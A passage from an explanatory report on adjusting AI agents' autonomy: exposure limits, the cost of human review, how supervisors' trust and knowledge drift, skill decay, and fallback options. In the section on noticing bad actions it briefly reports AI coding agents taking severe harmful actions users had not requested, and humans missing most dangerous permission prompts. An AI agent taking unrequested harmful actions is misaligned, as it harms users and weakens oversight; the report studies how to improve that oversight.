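| Delete data irreversibly | The system logs the proposal |
| Pay a large sum | The system drafts the payment for approval |
| Commit an outside party | The agent pauses and a person takes over |

The agent can read data, add records and make small payments without drawing on the reserve. The cap that separates small payments from large ones stays fixed when the budget grows, so a larger budget does not let the agent treat large refunds as small ones. But because small payments don't reduce the reserve, the budget would not stop a customer who repeatedly asks for $480 refunds, unless another rule counts those refunds together.

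### How stakes rise without a decision

Stakes often rise without a deliberate decision, such as a manager raising a payment ceiling, that would make the change obvious. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn that an agent's deployment can become unbounded "without any explicit institutional decision" as its tools, credentials and surroundings change. They also point to platforms where staff build many agents from shared parts. An overly broad credential template there could affect every agent at once without showing up in an assessment of any one of them.

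Growth in volume is even easier to miss. A useful measure is the loss that a fault could cause before someone stops it:

exposure = actions per day × loss per action × days until someone stops the agent

Suppose the refund shop pays 500 refunds a month, averaging £30, and a fault makes every refund wrong until the shop notices it six days later. The shop would pay about 100 bad refunds in that time, costing £3,000. At 5,000 refunds a month, the same fault would cost £30,000, even though the £50 ceiling is unchanged. The shop can offset the growth by noticing faults sooner, which may cost less than approving ten times as many refunds.

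Several limits would catch this kind of growth:

| What grows | What to limit |
|---|---|
| Value of each action | Largest possible loss, including losses to customers and suppliers |
| Number of actions | Total value per day, and the exposure calculated above |
| Repeated requests | Number and total value per customer or payee |
| Reach of one action | Number of people or records it can affect |
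| Tools and credentials | Any addition to the list approved at the last promotion |
| Number of agents | One shared budget for all agents that react to the same events |

The organisation should base the limits on the figures it used to decide the promotion. If the shop accepted an exposure of £3,000, reaching £3,000 should prompt a review even if the agent has made no mistakes. The agent can keep handling refunds within the limit while staff approve any beyond it. Raising the limit should need the same approval as a promotion, or a busy manager will increase it whenever it gets in the way.

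### When demotion costs more than the agent's mistakes

High stakes do not always justify human review, because review takes time. The condition for requiring it becomes p × d × L > c + w, where w is the expected cost of waiting. Suppose a security agent wants to disconnect a server that an intruder may control. If a wrong disconnection would cost $50,000, the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a reviewer would stop 80 per cent of its errors, review would save $400 on average. If the intruder could do $10,000 of damage while the agent waits, requiring approval makes the company worse off.

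Some actions must happen too quickly for anyone to approve them first. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which accept or decline a payment within milliseconds under rules set in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also supports more autonomy when a decision cannot wait for a competent review or when delay helps an attacker. If an action that cannot wait is also irreversible and nothing can check it independently, the remaining choice is not to automate it.

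If demoting an agent means giving the whole decision to someone less accurate, higher stakes strengthen the case for letting the agent decide. With $40,000 at stake, replacing an agent that errs 1 per cent of the time with a clerk who errs 2 per cent of the time adds $400 to the expected loss, plus the cost of the clerk's time. The clerk could still be the better choice if the clerk's errors are much cheaper or easier to undo.

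Too many reviews can also weaken oversight. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors among 100 payments a day may catch only 20 per cent among 400. If all the payments are equally likely to contain errors, the extra 300 reviews stop no additional errors, and they weaken the checks on the most valuable payments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of tightly limited actions will catch more errors than requiring approval for each one, but it leaves this hypothesis for future experiments to test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

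Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how often an agent asks for help with actions it was allowed to take alone. A high rate would show that the organisation is misdirecting its reviewers' attention.

An operator can often lower the stakes instead of the agent's autonomy. The travel agent can hold a fare without buying the ticket. A security agent can block a suspicious address and have the block expire automatically after an hour. The invoice agent could schedule a $40,000 payment for the next afternoon and notify the supplier and the finance team immediately, so either can stop it before the money leaves.

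## How does a person's picture of a rarely observed system go wrong?

Whenever an agent is demoted, people who may have seen little of its work for months take over decisions. Their *mental model* of the agent, or picture of what it does and where it fails, can go wrong in three ways. They may forget weaknesses they no longer run into, they may trust the agent more after a long spell without visible errors, or the agent may change while their picture of it stays the same.

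### Trust and calibration

Trust is how reliable a person believes a system to be. It can stay the same while calibration, the accuracy of that belief in each situation, gets worse. Suppose a supervisor once knew that the refund agent gets 5.5 per cent of damaged-goods refunds wrong, but now remembers only its overall error rate of 1.5 per cent. The supervisor trusts the agent as much as before, so a survey about trust would find no change, but the supervisor now expects far too few errors in damaged-goods refunds.

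Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on drivers. They argue that trust can fit some situations and not others, and they criticise researchers who try to maximise trust regardless of what the technology can do. They also find that common measures of trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

People's knowledge of a system may matter more in an emergency than their trust in it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. When the system failed, the drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted, but their trust had no effect. The second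 result is weak evidence because such a small study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

### Limits that never come up

Much of the research on how warnings fade also concerns adaptive cruise control. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published a simulator experiment in 2013, and Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes it in more detail. Three groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the system. One description was correct, another left out problems that drivers would meet, and the third added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

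As participants used the system, all their mental models moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Problems that drivers had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models.

Beggiato also measured whether drivers acted on what they knew. They worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and he treated a slower pace on it as a sign that they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the cruise control might not handle. Drivers with the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Those who expected the non-existent problems had become less watchful by the second drive.

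Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers and, from a lower start, among those whose description listed too many problems. Among drivers given the idealised description, it fell from drive to drive and never recovered, even though their mental models were becoming more accurate.

The experiment does not fully apply to supervisors because the extra problems were false, so drivers who dropped them had learned something true about the cruise control. To show that people also lose correct warnings, a study would need a system with real limits that its users happen not to encounter.

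Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, ran that test on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove a car with the system ten times on the same route within two months. The manual described real limits, but the ones drivers did not encounter still tended to disappear from their mental models.

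Meanwhile, their trust rose and then levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. Beggiato and colleagues found that it followed the *power law of learning*, in which a quantity changes with the number of sessions n roughly as:

a × nᵇ

Under this law, trust changes by the same proportion from the first drive to the second as from the fifth to the tenth, so most of the change comes early. By the end of the study, the drivers' trust was stable and fairly high, and they knew less about what the system could not do.

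Neither study included people who read the description and then stayed away from the car, so it is unclear whether the warnings faded because time passed or because each smooth drive seemed to contradict them. If time alone is responsible, every supervisor who reads a list of an agent's known weaknesses will forget it at some rate. But if smooth experience is responsible, the supervisors who watch the agent most could lose the warnings fastest if they watch only its easy work.

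However, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (2022) followed 39 people who had recently bought a car with adaptive cruise control and found that their understanding of it improved on average over six months, mainly because they understood its limits better. The drivers who improved already knew a good deal. Those who knew little did not improve, and some of them understood the system less well than at the start. One subgroup knew little but was highly confident.

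Two differences in method could explain why these owners learned about limits while Beggiato's drivers became less aware of them. The owners drove wherever they liked for half a year, so they probably met more kinds of situation than people on a fixed route. They also took the same knowledge test six times, and the questions may have reminded them of the limits.

The first explanation fits Walker and colleagues' proposal that researchers measure experience by the number of distinct situations a person has seen, rather than by time or distance alone. By that measure, someone who has checked 500 refunds for late parcels is still a beginner at checking refunds for damaged goods.

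Sampling makes such gaps likely. Suppose one of the agent's weaknesses affects one refund in 500, and the shop handles 500 refunds a month. Staff who approve every refund will meet the weakness about once a month. If they check only 5 per cent, they will meet it about once every 20 months. If four people share those checks equally, each will meet it about once every 80 months, and many will have left by then. Over a year or two, the checks could still give the shop a fair estimate of the overall error rate, even if nobody remembers what this particular error looks like.

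People who lack a specific memory may fall back on a general impression. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants carried expectations from their most recent task with an AI system into the next, even when the tasks differed. They seemed to form one impression of the whole system. This is awkward for organisations that set a separate autonomy level for each kind of task. A supervisor may have the same expectations of an agent for late parcels and damaged goods, even though its permissions for the two differ.

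### What smooth use does to drivers

A reliable system's good performance can also make the person monitoring it less watchful. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies in Munich that tested this. The simulated car steered, accelerated and braked by itself, but the driver had to keep monitoring it. Each of 45 people made five 25-minute drives along an urban commuting route, one or two days apart.

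For 22 drivers, the system handled every situation until the end of the last drive. In every drive, the other 23 met five situations that the system could not handle, such as a left turn or heavy rain. Each time, the car sounded a signal, displayed a request to take over and switched its automation off four seconds later.

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the system failed without warning for both groups. The car was approaching a construction barrier in its lane, with a 10 km/h speed-limit sign 50 metres before the barrier. The system did not respond to either, and the display still showed it as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had about 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

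| Measure | No announced limits (22 people) | Announced limits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, on a five-point scale | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Share of time with eyes off the road | About 20%, with no clear trend | About 20%, with no clear trend |
| Length of single glances away from the road | Grew over the first four drives | Grew only slightly |
| Share of time looking at the instrument display | Lower | Higher |
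| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 people (86%) | 15 people (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 people | 4 people |
| Collided | 2 people | 1 person |

Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted sooner to the silent failure. A randomly chosen driver from that group would have reacted before a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 67 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 51 to 84 per cent, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero. The counts in the table are weaker evidence than the reaction times. With groups of this size, a gap as large as 86 versus 65 per cent would arise by chance about one time in six.

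Nkusi and colleagues also conclude that the announced limits restrained trust. This is harder to accept, because the second group already reported lower trust before its first drive, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly over the five sessions. The researchers ran the studies in spring and autumn 2024 and did not assign people to the groups at random. So at least part of the difference between 3.54 and 3.21 may have existed from the start.

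A crude measure of attention can miss a change. The share of time drivers spent with their eyes off the road stayed near 20 per cent, probably because the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at once or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. Within those thresholds, single glances grew longer in the group without announced limits, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically. Glances shortened again in the fifth and final drive, and the researchers suspect that participants expected something unusual. If so, they were more alert when the failure occurred than ordinary commuters would be.

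Drivers who had encountered the system's limits also looked at the instrument display more, which Nkusi and colleagues interpret as better monitoring. But the requests to take over appeared on that display, so some drivers may have been waiting for the next one. That habit would not help in a failure without a warning, yet this group still did better when such a failure happened.

Each participant had used the automation for only about two hours when it failed. Nkusi and colleagues cite similar evidence from four-week tests on limited-access roads, in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel, though the cars used technology from 2017.

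### What time away does to trust

Nkusi and colleagues measured trust before and after each drive, so they could also see how it changed between drives. In both groups, average trust rose slightly during the drives and dipped slightly over the following day or two. The dips were clearest after the early sessions and shrank later. Trust before a drive was still higher by the fourth and fifth sessions than at the start. Smooth use thus raised trust and time away lowered it, with smooth use having the stronger effect over these two weeks. Unlike in the earlier drives, trust fell during the final one, after the silent failure.

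The dips were small, and Nkusi and colleagues did not test them separately from the other changes in trust. They chose gaps of one or two days because Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 research on memory suggests that people forget most within about 30 hours. The data cannot show whether the dips level off after that or continue for months.

Lower trust would not restore a lost mental model. A supervisor who returns after a long break may feel less sure of the agent in general and still not remember that it handles refunds for damaged goods poorly. The supervisor would then probably check more refunds of every kind and spend most of the extra effort on late parcels.

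It is also unclear whether leaving an agent alone resembles time away or smooth use. The drivers in these experiments watched the car succeed, whereas a supervisor who has stopped looking at an agent sees neither successes nor failures, but may treat the absence of complaints as a sign of success. That would be a mistake in the refund shop, where customers who receive too much money rarely complain. Months without complaints could then raise trust as a run of smooth drives does, even though no one has checked any refunds. Walker and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in cars, where drivers occupied with other activities don't observe the system and so find it harder to calibrate their trust.

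### When the system changes and the picture does not

Someone who remembers a system perfectly can still misjudge it if the system has changed. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They called an update *compatible* if it fits users' prior experience with the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, the machine-learning methods of the time did not produce compatible updates. They proposed changing the training objective to penalise new errors, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

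An incompatible update can do harm even when it makes the system more accurate. Suppose the refund shop's staff know that damaged goods are the weak spot, so they check every such refund and catch 80 per cent of the errors. The old version of the agent gets 1.5 per cent of all refunds wrong, and 0.62 per cent still go wrong after the checks. A new version gets 1 per cent wrong in both categories. If staff go on checking only damaged goods, 0.84 per cent of refunds now go wrong after the checks:

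| | Late parcels (80% of refunds) | Damaged goods (20% of refunds) | All refunds before checks | All refunds after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.5% wrong | 5.5% wrong | 1.5% wrong | 0.62% wrong |
| New version | 1% wrong | 1% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.84% wrong |

The new version of the agent makes a third fewer errors than the old one, but about a third more errors reach customers. Staff still rely on what they correctly learned about the old version, so they look for errors in the wrong places.

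When people are shown how a system has changed, the choice of examples matters a great deal. In an experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simple software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system replaced the agent with the ready-made version that best matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

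When an update made the agent worse across a range of boards, people who saw both versions on the board where they had just made their corrections chose the better version only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the versions on a board where their scores differed most chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. For updates that helped, the two groups did about equally well across the range of boards.

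The familiar board misled people because the update often worked there. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 74 per cent of updates improved performance on the board where the corrections were made, compared with 65 per cent on average across all boards. A supervisor could make the same mistake after watching an upgraded refund agent handle the cases that prompted the upgrade.

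Two features of the experiment may limit how well it applies to workplaces. Participants had made the corrections themselves, so they may have wanted to believe that their effort had helped. The researchers could also find the most revealing board because they could score both versions on every board, whereas a shop would first need cases whose right answers it already knows. Solomon and colleagues also note that none of the participants were experts in the task.

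### Do people notice when a system gets worse?

People in Solomon's experiment at least knew about the update. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) studied what happened when a system got worse in the middle of a session. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, and a hidden operator sometimes introduced flaws into its answers. The researchers were testing software, also called CRiDiT, that kept a running estimate of each person's trust. The estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 degradations. People with experience in the field reacted no more reliably than the others.

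Trust sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Among people without a background in finance, average trust rose slightly after the chatbot got worse. When the operator arranged a correction, trust fell in three of nine cases. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can reveal a flaw the person had missed. On 26 occasions when the software rated people's trust as too high, the only response was a fixed on-screen request to verify the output. Trust did not change on 21 of those occasions.

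These figures need considerable caution. Whether a person accepted the chatbot's answer accounted for about 85 per cent of the trust estimate, and the person's ratings had only a slight effect. The estimate could therefore show little change in trust for someone who noticed a flaw but accepted the answer anyway. The operator also decided which flaws to introduce and how serious they were. Ding and colleagues say that their findings describe the software and do not show how users behave in general.

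A larger data set contains a similar pattern. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, participants decided whether to use the system's answer, learned whether it was right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, they left their previous rating unchanged.

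It is tempting to read this as stubbornness, but a good statistician would often hardly move either. The original analysis of these trials compared people with a standard rule for updating beliefs:

expected reliability = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's initial estimate, S is the number of observations the estimate counts for, and c and f are the numbers of correct and failed answers seen since. If someone starts at 80 per cent with S = 10, one correct answer should raise the estimate only to 81.8 per cent, which many people would round back to 80. One failure should lower it to 72.7 per cent, which is easier to notice. Biswas and colleagues found the same tendency in the data. A rating was more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. They list rounding and small unreported changes among the possible reasons for the flat ratings.

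The rule also explains why a long run of good results makes people slow to change their estimate. After 100 more correct answers, the same person's estimate should be 98.2 per cent, and a single failure should lower it only to 97.3 per cent. This is sensible if the system has not changed. If it has, most of those 100 answers came from the old version, and giving them full weight hides any deterioration. A supervisor who was not told about an upgrade can therefore reason correctly from everything they have seen and still be badly wrong.

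Another weakness of the rule as a guide for supervisors is that it tracks only an estimate of the agent's overall reliability. A failure on a damaged-goods refund barely changes that estimate, but it may be the only recent reminder of where the agent is weak. A supervisor who updates the estimate correctly but forgets what kind of case the agent failed on loses the more useful information.

### Months without observing an agent

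No published experiment appears to have tested people who had gone months without observing an AI agent they were responsible for. The closest evidence comes mostly from drivers and covers short time spans. Nkusi's participants were away for a day or two at a time. Beggiato's participants made three drives over six weeks or ten over two months, and the new car owners could use their system whenever they drove. The chatbot and grid-world studies measured trust or choices within a single session.

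*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises the same concern about research on AI assistance as a whole. Researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and calibration right after people use a system, then draw conclusions about the long term. The paper does cite a field study of logistics professionals, whose trust in an AI system grew over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their workplace is closer to the refund shop than a driving simulator is, but the professionals were still using the system.

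The three routes do not apply equally well to a supervisor who has been away for months. Rising trust is the least certain to apply, because it depends on how people interpret silence. Trust dipped slightly between drives, which suggests that absence could even lower it. Forgetting limits that never come up seems more likely to apply, because a supervisor who sees none of the agent's work never sees it reach a limit. But the driving studies do not show how quickly people forget a warning when nothing contradicts it.

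A supervisor's picture of an agent can become wrong even if they forget nothing, because the agent may change without their seeing it. If the risk of a change is 5 per cent each month, the chance that nothing has changed after six months is 74 per cent. If the supervisor also has only an even chance of remembering a particular weakness, the chance that they remember it and that nothing has changed is about 37 per cent (0.74 × 0.5). Asking supervisors which refunds the agent is likely to get wrong, and comparing their answers with recent checked cases, could reveal these problems, but asking how much they trust the agent would not.

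## Can the person who gets the authority back still supervise?

A demotion helps only if whoever takes over makes better decisions than the agent did alone. Suppose the refund agent's error rate has risen from 1 to 3 per cent, so the shop has staff approve every refund again. Staff would need to catch two in three errors to bring the rate that reaches customers back to 1 per cent. If they catch only one in seven, 2.6 per cent of refunds still go wrong, and the shop is paying staff to review every refund.

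A supervisor must be able to notice when a proposed action is wrong, and to do the work when the agent can't be trusted with it. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. A clerk who can work out any refund correctly may still approve a wrong one late in the afternoon, and a new colleague may sense that an amount looks odd without knowing the right one.

### Noticing one bad action among many

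Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The command existed only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

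Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Rarity may explain more, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and approving had always been right until the dangerous one appeared.

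Testers also added little to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, which raises the share stopped by either from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If testers and the check had failed independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of those commands, so commands that were hard for the check seem to have been hard for people too. A person who saw only the check's doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

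These results need some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer protecting a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

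The experiment also measured fatigue from many prompts, not the effect of disuse. A supervisor who returns after six months is rested, as the testers were early in a session, but may have forgotten what the agent's mistakes look like, and the testers' 17 per cent doesn't measure how much that forgetting matters.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. The gap still suggests that people read plans. A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which is hard to see from a single command.

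Many users also reduce the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. A manager who decides that an agent must again get approval for each action therefore has to make sure that staff cannot override this in their own settings.

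### Doing the work after a long break

In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course. The students had to use 12 stitches to close a slit in a silicone tube 6 mm wide. None had practised such stitching for more than an hour since the course.

| Measure (median) | After the course | One year later | Share of the original improvement kept |
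|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes | 76% |
| Errors | 42 | 56 | 68% |
| Quality score, from 4 to 12 | 9 | 7 | 60% |

The shares are rough estimates, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for errors runs from 25 to 92 per cent. The students had also warmed up before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later, so the lack of a warm-up may explain some of the apparent loss.

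After a break of about five minutes, the students repeated the task. Their speed returned to the level it had reached after the course, but their quality score did not, and they still made a median of five more errors than before. If the same happens with refunds, a manager who judges returning staff by how fast they clear the queue will conclude too soon that they have recovered.

A person may keep most of an improvement and still fall below the required standard. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 studies. In one of them, 46 US navy medics were trained to open an emergency airway through the neck. Six months later, 32 per cent of those retested still met the standard, and at 12 months 14 per cent of another group did. In a group that had one refresher session, 60 per cent met it at 24 months. The groups were small, but the refresher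 result suggests that a little practice can matter more than the length of the gap.

Experience seems to reduce the loss of skill. In another study in the review, 16 urologists repeated exercises on a robotic surgery simulator after six weeks away. Accuracy fell in the whole group, but more among trainees than experts.

As with the recency rules for health workers, the research offers no clear time limit. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* (Gent and Kainth, 2022) cites some studies in which people kept their skills for 14 months and others in which skills had declined by six months. Refund work also depends more on rules and judgement than on manual skill, and the two kinds of skill may fade differently.

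### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots are a closer comparison, because many of them supervise automation for most of a flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flight time, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make, turned off.

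The pilots still handled the aircraft well. With both systems off, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions during the arrival, although they missed more speed and altitude targets than with the autopilot on.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to find their way using radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. All but one could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, yet only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

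Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would have announced them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
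| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out the cause in time. An organisation that tests only whether its supervisors notice errors could therefore overestimate how well they would cope. The pilots noticed far more than Anthropic's testers did, but they were flying the aircraft and using the instruments the faults affected.

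The study has no measurements from before these pilots began to use automation, so it cannot prove that their skills had declined. Most of them had also never flown to the airport in the simulation, and their co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, gave no advice. But the pattern resembles a 1971 result that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that after four months without flying, people kept well-learned control skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognise abnormal situations. A person who takes over from an AI agent relies mostly on abilities like the ones that declined.

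Attention may matter as much as practice. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. But the correlation could also arise because some people are less attentive, with or without automation.

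### Doctors without their AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the doctors used it on some days and not on others.

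The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

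The patients may have differed in other ways. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, a pattern that chance fluctuations would also produce.

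Another figure in the study makes the explanation less certain. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. The gap could be due to chance, the doctors could have become worse even with the AI's help, or the new patients could have had fewer adenomas.

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to these and other critics that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

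Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and in 27.2 per cent afterwards. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

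Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also studied a hospital where examinations with and without AI took place during the same period. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, detection without AI did not decline. The study covered a single centre, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, points out that the research team included developers of the AI.

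The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose skill when AI helps them. The AI in those studies works alongside the doctor, whereas an agent that handles refunds alone for months leaves people with much less practice. The lack of a clear effect in the studies is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In an influential 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that reliable automation makes the remaining human job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, along with the duty to take over when the automatic system fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who was once experienced "may now be an inexperienced one".

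Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They lack a current picture of the process, too. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before building up that picture. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

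Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to suffer, but the later evidence supports only part of this. Casner's pilots kept most of their physical skill but struggled with navigation and diagnosis. The microsurgery students lost physical skill, but they had trained for only eight hours. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether experienced doctors lose any skill.

Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch effectively for errors for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Anthropic's testers instead faced constant requests, but staying ready for dangerous ones was just as hard. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. This suggests that staff who work out refunds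 themselves would spot a strange case sooner than staff who approve the agent's answers.

How far the argument applies to an AI agent depends on which cases the agent hands to staff. If it hands over only the conversations it cannot resolve, staff get the rare, hard cases with little practice, as Bainbridge feared. A demotion returns every refund to staff, and because most refunds are easy, staff get practice quickly. The microsurgery students regained their speed after one attempt. The first few days after a demotion are probably the riskiest, so the hardest cases should wait or go to the most experienced person.

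A more lasting problem is that some supervisors may never have learned the work. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Casner's pilots had all learned to fly on basic instruments, and Budzyń's doctors were experienced before the AI arrived. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who showed no loss either, had each done at least 100 colonoscopies. These studies therefore provide little evidence about a clerk who joins the shop after the agent has taken over. That clerk has no old skill to recover and needs training from the beginning.

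### Which fallback asks for something people can do?

A manager who lowers an agent's autonomy can choose among several fallbacks, and they make very different demands on people:

| Fallback | What people have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Stay alert through many harmless requests | People may miss most of the bad ones |
| Approve a plan | Understand the goal and judge the steps together | The agent may depart from the plan |
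| Automated check | Write the rules, deal with blocked actions and look for misses | The check has to suit the task |
| Narrower permission | Set a limit and handle the cases beyond it | Errors within the limit continue |
| Stop | Do all the work or accept a delay | The organisation needs enough people who can do it |

Requiring a person to approve each action after a failure depends on the ability that Anthropic's testers lacked. It suits a small number of actions that the reviewer understands well. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment does not contradict this advice, because a person reviewing one important change knows that it deserves attention. However, the experiment did not measure how well such reviews work.

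People make fewer judgements when they approve a plan instead of each action. This works best when the software can hold the agent to the approved steps. For refunds, the shop could approve a rule such as "refund cracked screens in full within 30 days" and have the payment system block anything outside it. Staff would then judge one rule instead of 500 payments.

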